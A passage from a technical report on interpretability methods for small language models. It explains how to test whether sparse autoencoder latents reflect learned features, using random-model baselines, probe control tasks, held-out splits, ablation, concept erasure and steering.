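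$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ can be any direction of length 1 at right angles to $r$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly at right angles to any particular feature. Training can therefore choose $u$ close to the feature and give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. That is higher than the average of 0.465 that an ordinary SAE reached for the known vectors of the Sparse Transformer.

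Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any random start lies within 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, so soft-frozen latents almost certainly can't match an arbitrary feature exactly. They can still capture a good deal of information about it.

When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a direction a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting position, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. With the directions fixed at uniformly random values, it was 0.562, so even a little freedom to move apparently accounts for much of the score.

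Trained and frozen SAEs tied on causal editing outside layer 12 because the test barely worked there, so we can learn little about the SAEs from these ties. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that changes nothing fails completely on the first part and succeeds on the second, so it scores about 0.5. On layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, whether trained or frozen. One frozen SAE on Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance.

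Across all settings, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the scores were equal, because each SAE had only three seeds. The auto-interpretation comparison used a single run.

The main criticism still holds despite these objections. A one-latent probe on an SAE with random detecting vectors scored 0.638, so a score of 0.65 is poor evidence that the SAE learned the concept during training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to dictionary size, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will separate the two classes by chance. This may happen more easily in small models. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a similarity to it of about 0.09. In Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and 32,768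 latents, the similarity would be about 0.18. Korznikov and colleagues did not test a model that small.

If trained latents only tie with a random control, the metric can't support the claim. The tie doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless, because the metric may miss a real difference. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues likewise accept that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. Average scores are also a poor guide to individual latents, since a few excellent latents hardly change the mean of a random sample.

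### A minimal protocol for a small model

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen SAEs alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each metric separately. A study of a named latent in a small model also needs a random language model and a comparison for that particular latent:

1. Choose what to randomise according to the claim. A claim that the model learned a feature calls for a random model, a claim about when the latent fires calls for a frozen encoder, and a claim about its direction or effect calls for a frozen decoder.
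2. For the random model, randomise the layers but keep the learned embeddings and the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Anything that token identity can explain then remains available to the control.
3. Train every SAE on the same text, with the same number of latents and the same L0. Treat a soft-frozen SAE as partly trained.
4. Measure the floor of each metric, for example with the noise control for descriptions, a constant answer for classification and an edit that changes nothing for causal tests.
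5. Score at least 100 active latents from each SAE with the same prompts and the same hard negatives. Record how often each latent fires and its token distribution entropy.
6. Compare the named latent with random latents of similar entropy and firing rate. If $b$ of $n$ random latents score at least as well, the chance of such a result under the control is roughly $p = (b+1)/(n+1)$.
7. Repeat the training with at least three seeds, and report the differences together with their spread.

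With 99 random latents, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01. If the researcher picked the named latent as the best of many, the formula gives too small a $p$. A fair comparison then uses the best latent from each of several random SAEs, chosen in the same way and scored on held-out texts.

Running these controls on small models takes little time or money. Heap and colleagues needed about one hour on a single GPU for each version of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M, and about five for Pythia-410M. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an auto-interpretation pipeline, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 at $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent per latent.

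A correctly named latent for a single word will often score no higher than the random model in step 6, because random models also have accurate word latents. The researcher can still claim that the latent detects the word, but needs other evidence to claim that the model learned to represent the word.

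## Four kinds of memorisation that can pass for a feature

A random control estimates what a latent would score if the model or the SAE had learned nothing. But a latent can also score well because the probe, the search for the best latent, the SAE or the language model has stored the answers to particular examples. A test set reveals this memorisation only if it contains something new to the part that memorised, so each case needs its own split or control.

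### A probe that learns the labels by heart

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the labels without any help from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with control tasks, which have random but consistent labels. For a probe that assigns each word one of 45 parts of speech, they build the control as follows:

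1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with each tag as common as in real text. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and score it on new sentences.

No language model can have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. New sentences alone don't expose this, because most of their words also occurred in training. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

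$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are the results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

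The large network is 0.1 points better than the linear probe at real tags and 21.6 points better at random ones, so its small lead on the real task may come from the network itself. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is the usual way to restrain one, but it left selectivity at 4.1. Cutting the number of training sentences raised selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary facts.

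A large probe can also combine information in a way the model may not. The 1,000-unit network often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them.

A one-latent probe for a yes-or-no task has only a weight and an offset, so it can't memorise tags for thousands of words. Memorisation is a greater risk for dense probes and for a classifier that uses all 16,000 latents, like the one Gallifant and colleagues trained. If a dense probe's score is used as the ceiling for a latent, memorised words raise that score and make the latent look worse than it is.

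The random labels have to belong to something that recurs in the test data. If each film review gets its own random label, every probe will score about 50% on new reviews, so the control is uninformative. Researchers could instead attach the labels to words, products or publishers. Synthetic tasks are more prone to this kind of memorisation because the same few symbols and templates recur. In a language with only four brackets, a probe can memorise four random labels perfectly. The control score is then 100% and selectivity can't be positive, so a control based on position or a random model is more useful.

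### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at learning the task. For them, probing estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the structure in the activations, and restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

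Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they change the activations and keep the real labels. A control function $c$ removes the context, for example by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for its word. The gain is the information that remains beyond the word:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

If "love" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, knowing the word leaves one bit of uncertainty about its part-of-speech tag, so an activation that determines the tag has a gain of one bit. The gain is zero for "the", which always has the same tag. The estimated information about the tag was higher for the transformer BERT than for the control in only five of 11 languages. On the harder task of labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT contained at most 12% more information than the control. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that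 parts of speech are not a very informative test, because the word alone usually determines the tag.

The argument by Pimentel and colleagues also shows why information is the wrong target for a claim about a latent. As long as no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. A powerful enough probe could then find almost any property of the text, whether or not the model had done anything with it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Someone who says that one latent detects nouns is making a claim about ease of extraction, that a single direction and a threshold are enough, so limiting the probe is part of the test. The gain is also useful, because if a noun latent does no better than a word list, there is little reason to think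 it responds to grammar.

### Control scores also depend on the model

Selectivity has another problem. It treats accuracy on random labels as a property of the probe, since the model can't have learned those labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by repeating a control task on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with its weights reset to random values. Accuracies are in percent:

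| Probe | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Selectivity, trained model | Real tags, random model | Random tags, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The learned prompt is a trained prefix that makes GPT-2 itself produce the tag. It has the worst selectivity of the three methods. On the random model, however, it scores barely above the 12.58% achieved by always giving the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least on its own.

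The two controls disagree because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the word can be identified from the activations. For all three methods, accuracy on random tags was lower with the untrained model than with the trained one, so it depends on how easily word identity can be read from the activations as well as on the probe. Some word identity survives in a random transformer, as the single-token latents described earlier also show. This explanation fits Hewitt and Liang's results, in which the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags in ELMo's first layer and about 65% in its second.

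Selectivity is therefore most reliable for comparing probes on the same activations. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may reflect the probe's access to word identity. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to question a comparison of ELMo's layers. A probe on the first layer labels parts of speech slightly more accurately than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. The first layer's lead may come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

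### Shuffling labels within a position

A probe can memorise positions as well as words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to position. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both well above the small range. They saved each model's activations while it reasoned through a question in writing, then copied each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled each activation by whether that answer was correct. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by inferring an activation's position and predicting the success rate for that position.

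One control gives each position a random label that all questions share, while preserving the overall success rate. A probe can predict these labels only by working out the position. The other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 4 of 20 questions succeed at position 10, 4 are still labelled as successes after the shuffle, but they are chosen at random.

| Model | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, random label per position | AUROC, labels shuffled within a position |
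|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are averages over 25 reasoning tasks. Shuffling within a position is the more direct comparison because it preserves the shortcut that worried the researchers. For Llama, that shortcut scores 0.552, so most of the probe's lead over guessing must come from differences between activations at the same position. On one Qwen task, about judging causes, the probe's AUROC was only 0.524, which is 0.042 above this control, so the probe gives almost no evidence there.

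The same design would work for latents. If text length predicts the topic of a news article, a researcher can shuffle the topic labels among articles of equal length. A latent that tracks only length will score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. This would be a good test of the latent described earlier that scored highly on three news topics.

### Lucky latents

A probe on one latent can memorise very little, but choosing that latent from thousands is a form of fitting too. Suppose an SAE has $N$ latents that fire independently and at random on half of $n$ texts, and half of the texts carry the concept. A latent agrees with a label if it fires on a positive text or stays off on a negative one. The expected number of latents that agree with at least $m$ labels is

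$$E = N \sum_{j=m}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

For 24,576 latents, the number in the GPT-2 small SAEs from the LessWrong series, this gives:

| Texts | Labels matched | Latents expected to do so by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 16 | 145 |
| 20 | At least 18 | 5 |
| 20 | All 20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | At least 70 | 1 |
| 100 | At least 80 | 0.00001 |

With 20 texts, a latent that is right 80% of the time is no evidence of a feature, because a meaningless SAE would have about 145 such latents by luck. With 100 texts, the chance of reaching 80% by luck is negligible, but the luckiest latent would still reach about 70%. With the 4,000 training texts that SAEBench uses, the luckiest would reach only about 53%.

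Real latents differ from this idealisation in ways that can raise or lower the expected number of chance matches. Most fire rarely, which makes a chance match less likely. If each latent fired on 5% of the texts, it would have to fire on at least six of the ten positives to match 16 labels, and the expected number would fall from 145 to 0.04. Mean-pooled latents are less sparse, because a latent that fires on any token of a text has a mean above zero.

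A more flexible probe increases the number of latents that pass by chance. If the probe can give a latent a negative weight, latents that are wrong on 16 texts also pass, which doubles the number. If it can choose the threshold, a latent only has to rank the texts well. A random ranking puts all ten positives above all ten negatives once in 184,756 times, whereas a latent that fires at random matches all 20 labels about once in a million. Correlations between latents don't change the expected number, but they tend to make latents that pass by chance occur in groups, so several similar latents passing doesn't count as independent confirmation.

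Researchers can correct for this by selecting latents on one set of texts and testing them on another. A single lucky latent has a 0.6% chance of matching at least 16 of the labels on 20 fresh texts. If a researcher tests all 145 lucky latents this way, about one will pass again, so a long shortlist needs a larger second set. With 40 fresh texts and the same 80% requirement, the expected number that pass falls to 0.01.

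The same rule applies to choosing the layer, SAE, pooling method and threshold, because trying many of each is also a search. When there are too few texts to split, a researcher can shuffle the labels many times, repeat the entire search on each shuffle, and compare the best score on the real labels with the best scores on the shuffled ones.

Lucky latents are a greater risk in semantic tasks when people write or label the texts by hand, because those sets tend to be small, whereas a program can easily generate thousands of synthetic examples. Luck may have contributed to the poor transfer in the LessWrong series, but a change of wording could produce the same pattern.

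### One latent for every combination

A held-out set guards against latents that do well by luck, but it may not reveal that the SAE has memorised its training data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe what complete memorisation would look like. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They describe each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. With 216 names, there are about 93,000 combinations.

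A useful dictionary might have one latent for each value of each attribute, or about 430 in all. A dictionary that overfits would have one latent for each combination, such as "Mary is the answer, John is repeated, and Mary comes first". Whenever this latent fires, the answer is Mary, so its precision for "the answer is Mary" is perfect. But about 430 combinations have Mary as the answer, so the latent's recall is about 1/430, or 0.2%, and its F1 is 0.005. Someone who looked only at its top examples would see Mary in every one and might call it the Mary latent.

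Such a dictionary is also little use for changing the model's behaviour, since replacing one name means replacing the entire description. F1 easily rules out this kind of dictionary. Makelov and colleagues note that an F1 of $\alpha$ guarantees that precision and recall are both at least $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 0.67 for an F1 of 0.8.

Narrow synthetic data make this failure more likely. With ten names instead of 216, there are only 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 combinations, so an SAE with 1,024 latents can represent each one with its own latent. Sparsity training favours such latents for the same reason that it favours absorption, which is that the L1 penalty is smaller for one latent representing the sum of three attributes than for three separate latents. In ordinary text, most combinations of properties are too rare to get their own latents.

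Makelov and colleagues present complete memorisation as a worst case. Their main SAEs for this task had 1,024 latents and their largest had 8,192, far too few to memorise all 93,000 combinations. But they saw a milder version in one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The order of the two names has only two values, yet the SAEs split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common.

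Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation for this. When Makelov and colleagues retrained the SAEs with other random seeds or on other data, the new latents resembled the old ones more than chance would predict. They also built artificial activations from two equally common, round clouds of points. Even with unlimited data, an SAE with enough latents could reach a lower training loss by splitting the clouds than by using one latent for each.

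Another failure in the same head shows that a missing latent doesn't always mean too little data either. The SAEs found latents for most of the names that should come next but never for more than 22 of the repeated names, even though the researchers varied the number of latents and the sparsity penalty widely and trained on up to 100,000 examples. The repeated names had slightly weaker directions in the activations. When the researchers weakened the directions for the other names, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated names.

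To detect combination latents, a researcher can leave some combinations out of the SAE's training data while keeping every individual name in. A latent for Mary should still fire on a new pairing of Mary with Tom, but a latent for one training combination should mostly fail to. A random split of the prompts is a weak test because, if 100,000 training prompts are sampled uniformly at random from the 93,000 combinations, about two thirds of the combinations in any new sample will already have occurred in training.

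Comparing activation strengths on old and new combinations would reveal the failure, which counting every activation above zero could hide. Suppose the three attributes are equally strong and their directions are at right angles. If one attribute changes, the input to the combination latent falls to two thirds of its former value, and whether the latent still fires depends on its threshold.

### A transformer that stores its answers

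Combination latents can also describe the model accurately. A small transformer trained on a finite set of questions may store the answers, in which case an SAE that finds one latent per question has correctly identified what the model stores.

Addition modulo 97 is an example. The model receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 97, so 60 and 45 give 8. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 questions, and storing every answer takes about 62,000 bits. A transformer with several hundred thousand weights should have enough room for that. If it trains on all 9,409 questions, perfect accuracy doesn't show whether it has learned to add or memorised the answers.

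Holding out some pairs shows whether a model has learned the rule or only stored answers, provided that every number still occurs in training. A model that has only stored answers will get about 1% of the held-out pairs right by chance, while one that has learned the rule should do nearly as well on them as in training.

Both orders of a pair of numbers, such as (60, 45) and (45, 60), must go on the same side of the train-test split. If a researcher holds out a random 20% of the ordered pairs instead, about 80% of the held-out pairs will also appear in the training data in reverse order. A model that stores answers but ignores the order of the numbers would then score about 80% on the test without being able to add.

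The two models should also lead to different SAE latents:

| | Model that stores answers | Model that has learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | About 1% | Close to 100% |
| Likely latents before the answer is formed | Single numbers, and single pairs or arbitrary groups of pairs | Single numbers, and properties of the sum that hold for any pair |
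| "The answer is 8" latent near the output, on training pairs | Fires correctly | Fires correctly |
| The same latent on held-out pairs | Fires when the model answers 8, right or wrong | Fires when the sum is 8 |

The latent near the output is the most likely to mislead. Both models must produce "8" for every training pair with that answer, so both may have a direction for it. The latent would pass a test on any training pairs, including those that neither the SAE nor the probe had seen. Only pairs the language model never trained on can show whether the latent represents a computed sum or a stored answer.

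A model that has learned the rule need not have a separate latent for each sum. One way to add in a circle is to give each number an angle. With $\omega = 2\pi/97$, the model can use the identity

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The sum then appears as a point on a circle, and a latent that points in one direction fires for a range of sums, such as 10 to 30. This gives it low precision as a detector of "the sum is 20". Low precision does not show that the model has memorised its answers, since the latent treats new pairs in that range just like old ones. A held-out test should therefore check both the model's accuracy and whether latents behave consistently on new pairs, regardless of how the latents are labelled.

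In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer models, including recurrent networks and a transformer with about 830,000 parameters, on three tasks: whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, how a series of permutations of three objects combines, and how deeply nested a bracket is. Training used 50,000 sequences of length 40. There are about a trillion bit strings of that length, so stored strings can't explain success on new ones. A model could still have learned a method that works only up to length 40, so Jiang also tested lengths of up to 120. The transformers generalised worse to longer sequences than the recurrent networks on all three tasks.

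Testing on new inputs can't distinguish two rules that always give the same answer. Nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and Jiang found no exceptions in 17,844 positions. A model that only counts brackets will therefore pass every test of depth, at any length. The prefixes "([" and "[(" have the same depth but need different closing brackets next. A test can support the claim that a latent tracks which brackets are open only if its labels differ between such prefixes.

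Memorisation is a greater risk in synthetic tasks than in semantic ones, because small transformers often train on a short list of possible inputs. It is also easier to check for in synthetic tasks, since the researcher chooses the training data. With a published language model, a semantic task may use reviews or biographies that the model saw during training, and researchers can rarely rule this out.

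### Designing the split

A study of a small transformer trained from scratch can keep these explanations apart by dividing the data before any training starts:

1. Decide which examples belong together. Both orders of a sum, all sentences from one template, and all tokens of one document should stay on the same side of every split. Mehrafarin and Konstas had about 185 activations per question for Llama and kept them together, because activations from one piece of reasoning are strongly correlated.
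2. Withhold one group of combinations from the language model. Its accuracy on this group shows whether it has stored answers.
3. Train the SAE without a second group, which the language model did see. If the model answers these correctly but a latent stops firing, the SAE is the more likely source of the problem.
4. Use a third group to train the probe and to choose latents, layers and thresholds. If data are scarce, rotate the groups. Mehrafarin and Konstas scored each fifth of their questions with a probe trained on the other four fifths, and chose its settings within those four fifths.
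5. Score the chosen latent once, on a group that played no part in the earlier steps.

How new the last group should be depends on the claim. The test prompts of Makelov and colleagues use names, objects, places and a sentence template that do not occur in their training prompts. This is a demanding test for a latent that is supposed to track the order of two names, because it has to work for any names. The same test would be useless for a latent labelled "Mary", which needs new sentences about Mary.

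Once a language model has been published, researchers can no longer withhold combinations from its training data. The closest substitute is to test it on texts written after those data were collected. The model cannot have memorised these texts, but it may have memorised facts about the people or places in them.

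## Whether the model uses the feature

A good classification score, even on held-out data, shows only that a latent's activation correlates with a concept. The claim that the model uses the latent is stronger, because it implies that changing the latent's value would change the output. Classification can't test this, as Barez and colleagues note in their survey. Researchers have to change the latent's value and measure the output.

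### Readable information with no effect

A residual stream contains whatever earlier layers added to it, including information that later layers never use. Suppose an activation is $x = a f_1 + b f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal, and everything after this layer depends only on $f_1 \cdot x$. A probe along $f_2$ recovers $b$ perfectly, but changing $b$ has no effect on the output.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of trials where the model chose the wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The information was available, although the probe was trained on these trials, unlike the model's own output layer.

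*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares two rankings of the same SAE latents on a true-or-false task. The first ranks latents by their alignment with a probe's weights, and the second by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False". Many latents that ranked high for the probe had little influence on the answer, while a smaller group ranked high on both.

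Conversely, a poor probing score doesn't rule out that the model uses a feature. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

### Ablating a latent

An ablation removes a latent's contribution and measures what the model loses:

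1. Run the model on texts where the latent fires, and record its logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token.
2. Subtract the latent's contribution from the activation: $x' = x - z_i d_i$.
3. Run the remaining layers, and record how far the logit of the output named in the claim falls.
4. Repeat with random latents that fire about as often and make contributions of about the same size, since removing any large vector can do damage.
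5. Measure unrelated outputs as well, to distinguish a specific effect from general harm.

The SAE's reconstruction error can distort step 2. Some researchers replace $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and leave out latent $i$, which gives

$$\hat{x} - z_i d_i = (x - z_i d_i) - (x - \hat{x})$$

The last bracket is the SAE's reconstruction error. Removing it may harm the model even if latent $i$ has no effect. Subtracting latent $i$'s contribution from the original activation avoids this problem. If the latent is instead removed from the SAE's reconstruction, the right comparison is the full reconstruction with latent $i$ still in place.

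*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) expresses step 5 as a ratio, which it applies to a toy model with known features:

$$\text{Ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{mean absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

If the target falls by 0.6 and the others change by 0.02 on average, the specificity is 30. A value near 1 suggests general damage.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single word. They tested models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B, using random latents of matched magnitude at the same positions as controls. The logit for the word fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but many individual effects were small. The logit changed by more than 0.1, or about 10% in the word's odds, for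 58% of latents for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns. A significant average for a layer is therefore weak evidence about a particular latent.

The result also depended on the SAE. In SAEs from the LlamaScope family, trained on 8-billion-parameter models, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues call these latents locally redundant. A correctly named latent can have little lasting effect when other parts of the activation supply the same information.

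### What remains after one direction is gone

Jiang uses this kind of redundancy to argue that ablating one direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $h' = (0, y)$, which still contains the information. The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second.

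In Jiang's four-layer models, a probe refitted after the original probe's direction was deleted recovered the original accuracy in almost every case. On the bracket-depth task (Dyck), deleting the direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe still scored 100%. On Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and $S_3$ (how permutations of three objects combine), deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the models didn't use it.

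Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, an earlier method that keeps deleting directions until no linear probe works:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Fit a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
3. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance, or after 100 directions.
4. Delete all these directions while the model runs, and compare the loss with that from deleting an equal number of random directions.

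These are the results for the transformer, which has about 830,000 parameters and 128 dimensions. Each loss is a share of the model's original lead over chance, averaged over four seeds:

| Task | New probe's accuracy after erasure (chance) | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random directions | Loss, all erased directions | Loss, as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
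| $S_3$ | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Dyck | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On Parity and $S_3$, the model depends on this information, even though it looked unimportant when only one direction was deleted. On Dyck, the comparison at 32 directions is fairer than the one at 100, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is itself destructive. The losses varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.42 when 32 directions were deleted on Parity.

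Erasing the concept from Pythia-160M fine-tuned on Parity removed 71% of the model's lead over chance, compared with 2% for erasing random directions. Erasure was often incomplete in the pretrained models, and information may survive in a form that no linear probe can read. Erasing a concept may also remove other properties that accompany it, whereas erasing random directions usually leaves them all readable. Erasing a different readable property would therefore be a stricter control.

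Jiang tested probe directions rather than SAE latents, but the same argument applies to latents. If an ablation has no effect and a refitted probe still detects the concept, the model may be using the concept through other latents. A large, specific drop in performance is still good evidence for the narrower claim that the model depends on the ablated direction. On Dyck, for instance, ablating random directions that carried as much variation as the probe's caused almost no drop.

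The layer with the best classification score may be the wrong one for testing whether the model uses a feature. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted bracket depth best at the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction lowered performance most at layer 7, by 30.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction.

### Steering and the formal-language latents

Steering sets a latent to a chosen value $v$ and checks whether the output moves as its name predicts:

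$$x' = x + (v - z_i)\,d_i$$

1. Choose several values of $v$ within the range the latent reaches on real text.
2. Run the model at each value and record the outputs that the name predicts.
3. Move a random latent with a similar firing rate by the same amount.
4. Record unrelated outputs and whether the text remains grammatical. If the run uses the SAE's reconstruction, include one without any change to the latent.

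Success shows that a direction can produce a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the latent's ordinary activations produce that behaviour, especially if $v$ is larger than any value the latent naturally takes.

A steering test may fail because of a flaw in the experiment. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one latent's direction pointed opposite to the feature it matched. The first version of the steering test therefore pushed in the wrong direction, into a region that the toy model's output function sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

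Menon and colleagues steered latents in their two-block transformers using both positive and negative values. In Expr, the arithmetic language, setting the latent for "exactly one more expression needed" high should make the model finish after one more expression. But when a sequence needed four more, the model wrote four whether the latent was at its negative extreme, zero or its positive extreme. The latent's value also made no difference for sequences that needed one, two or eight. In the English fragment, changing the adjective latent had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

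These latents matched their labels well, but the expected effect did not appear. The transformer may still use the count, since other latents could also represent it. Menon and colleagues also measured generated text, which might stay the same when probabilities change only slightly.

Changing the SAE's training gave a different result. For two similar tokens with latent vectors $l_1$ and $l_2$, Menon and colleagues added a penalty that encourages

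$$g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) \approx \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2)$$

where $g$ runs the decoder and the rest of the transformer, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A partial change in the latents should then produce a matching partial change in the output. With this penalty, the adjective latent affected the output as expected, by promoting nouns, the only words that may follow an adjective in this grammar. Strong steering also made many sentences ungrammatical.

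The method found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible next words don't depend on context, and found none for the bracket or expression counters. Menon and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. So the earlier failure on adjectives was at least partly due to how the SAE was trained, but the failure on the counters remains unexplained.

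### Editing names in GPT-2 small

Ablation and steering change the strength of one latent, while activation editing replaces one value of an attribute with another, such as "Mary" with "Tom". Makelov and colleagues tested activation editing on GPT-2 small with the indirect object task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentences about Mary and John.

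To find out how well an edit could work, they built a supervised dictionary from labelled prompts. Its vector for an attribute value is the mean activation on prompts with that value, minus the mean over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{the answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The dictionary has similar vectors for the repeated name and for the order of the two names. To change the answer from Mary to Tom, we add $u_{\text{Tom}} - u_{\text{Mary}}$ to the activation. The dictionary serves as a reference point for SAEs because both describe an activation as a sum of vectors.

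The SAE test works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and a second version that differs only in the attribute to be changed.
2. Remove one latent that is active on the first prompt, and add one that is active on the second, at its value there.
3. Run the model, and check whether its next token matches the one it gives when the whole activation comes from the second prompt.
4. Measure how much of the reconstruction the removed latent accounted for. Without this check, the overfitting dictionary described earlier could succeed by replacing the whole sentence description.

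There are two ways to choose the latents in step 2. The first picks the latents that bring the activation closest to its target, which tests whether the dictionary separates the attributes at all. The second picks latents with a high F1 for "the answer is Mary" and "the answer is Tom". This also tests whether the latents' labels match their effects, so only the second method directly supports a claim about a feature.

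In their 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries. The final version, published in 2025, added newer designs and revised that conclusion. Ordinary L1-trained SAEs were still markedly worse, but gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, were competitive, and TopK SAEs were especially so. Both did best when the edit could use any suitable latents instead of those with matching names. An SAE with a frozen decoder did significantly worse, so training had helped.

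These favourable results come from SAEs trained on the task's own narrow prompts. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on general web text did even worse at editing than those trained on the task. They also did poorly in two checks that Makelov and colleagues made of what the reconstructions contained. The first replaced each activation with its reconstruction, to see whether that was sufficient for the task. The second replaced each activation with the average activation plus the SAE's error. If the model still performs well in the second check, the SAE has missed information needed for the task, and testing its latents one by one can't recover it.

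### Changing one fact about a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used editing to try to change one attribute of a city, Nobel laureate, verb, object or occupation without changing its other attributes. They tested Llama2-7B, which is larger than the models this report counts as small, and used only facts the model already predicted correctly.

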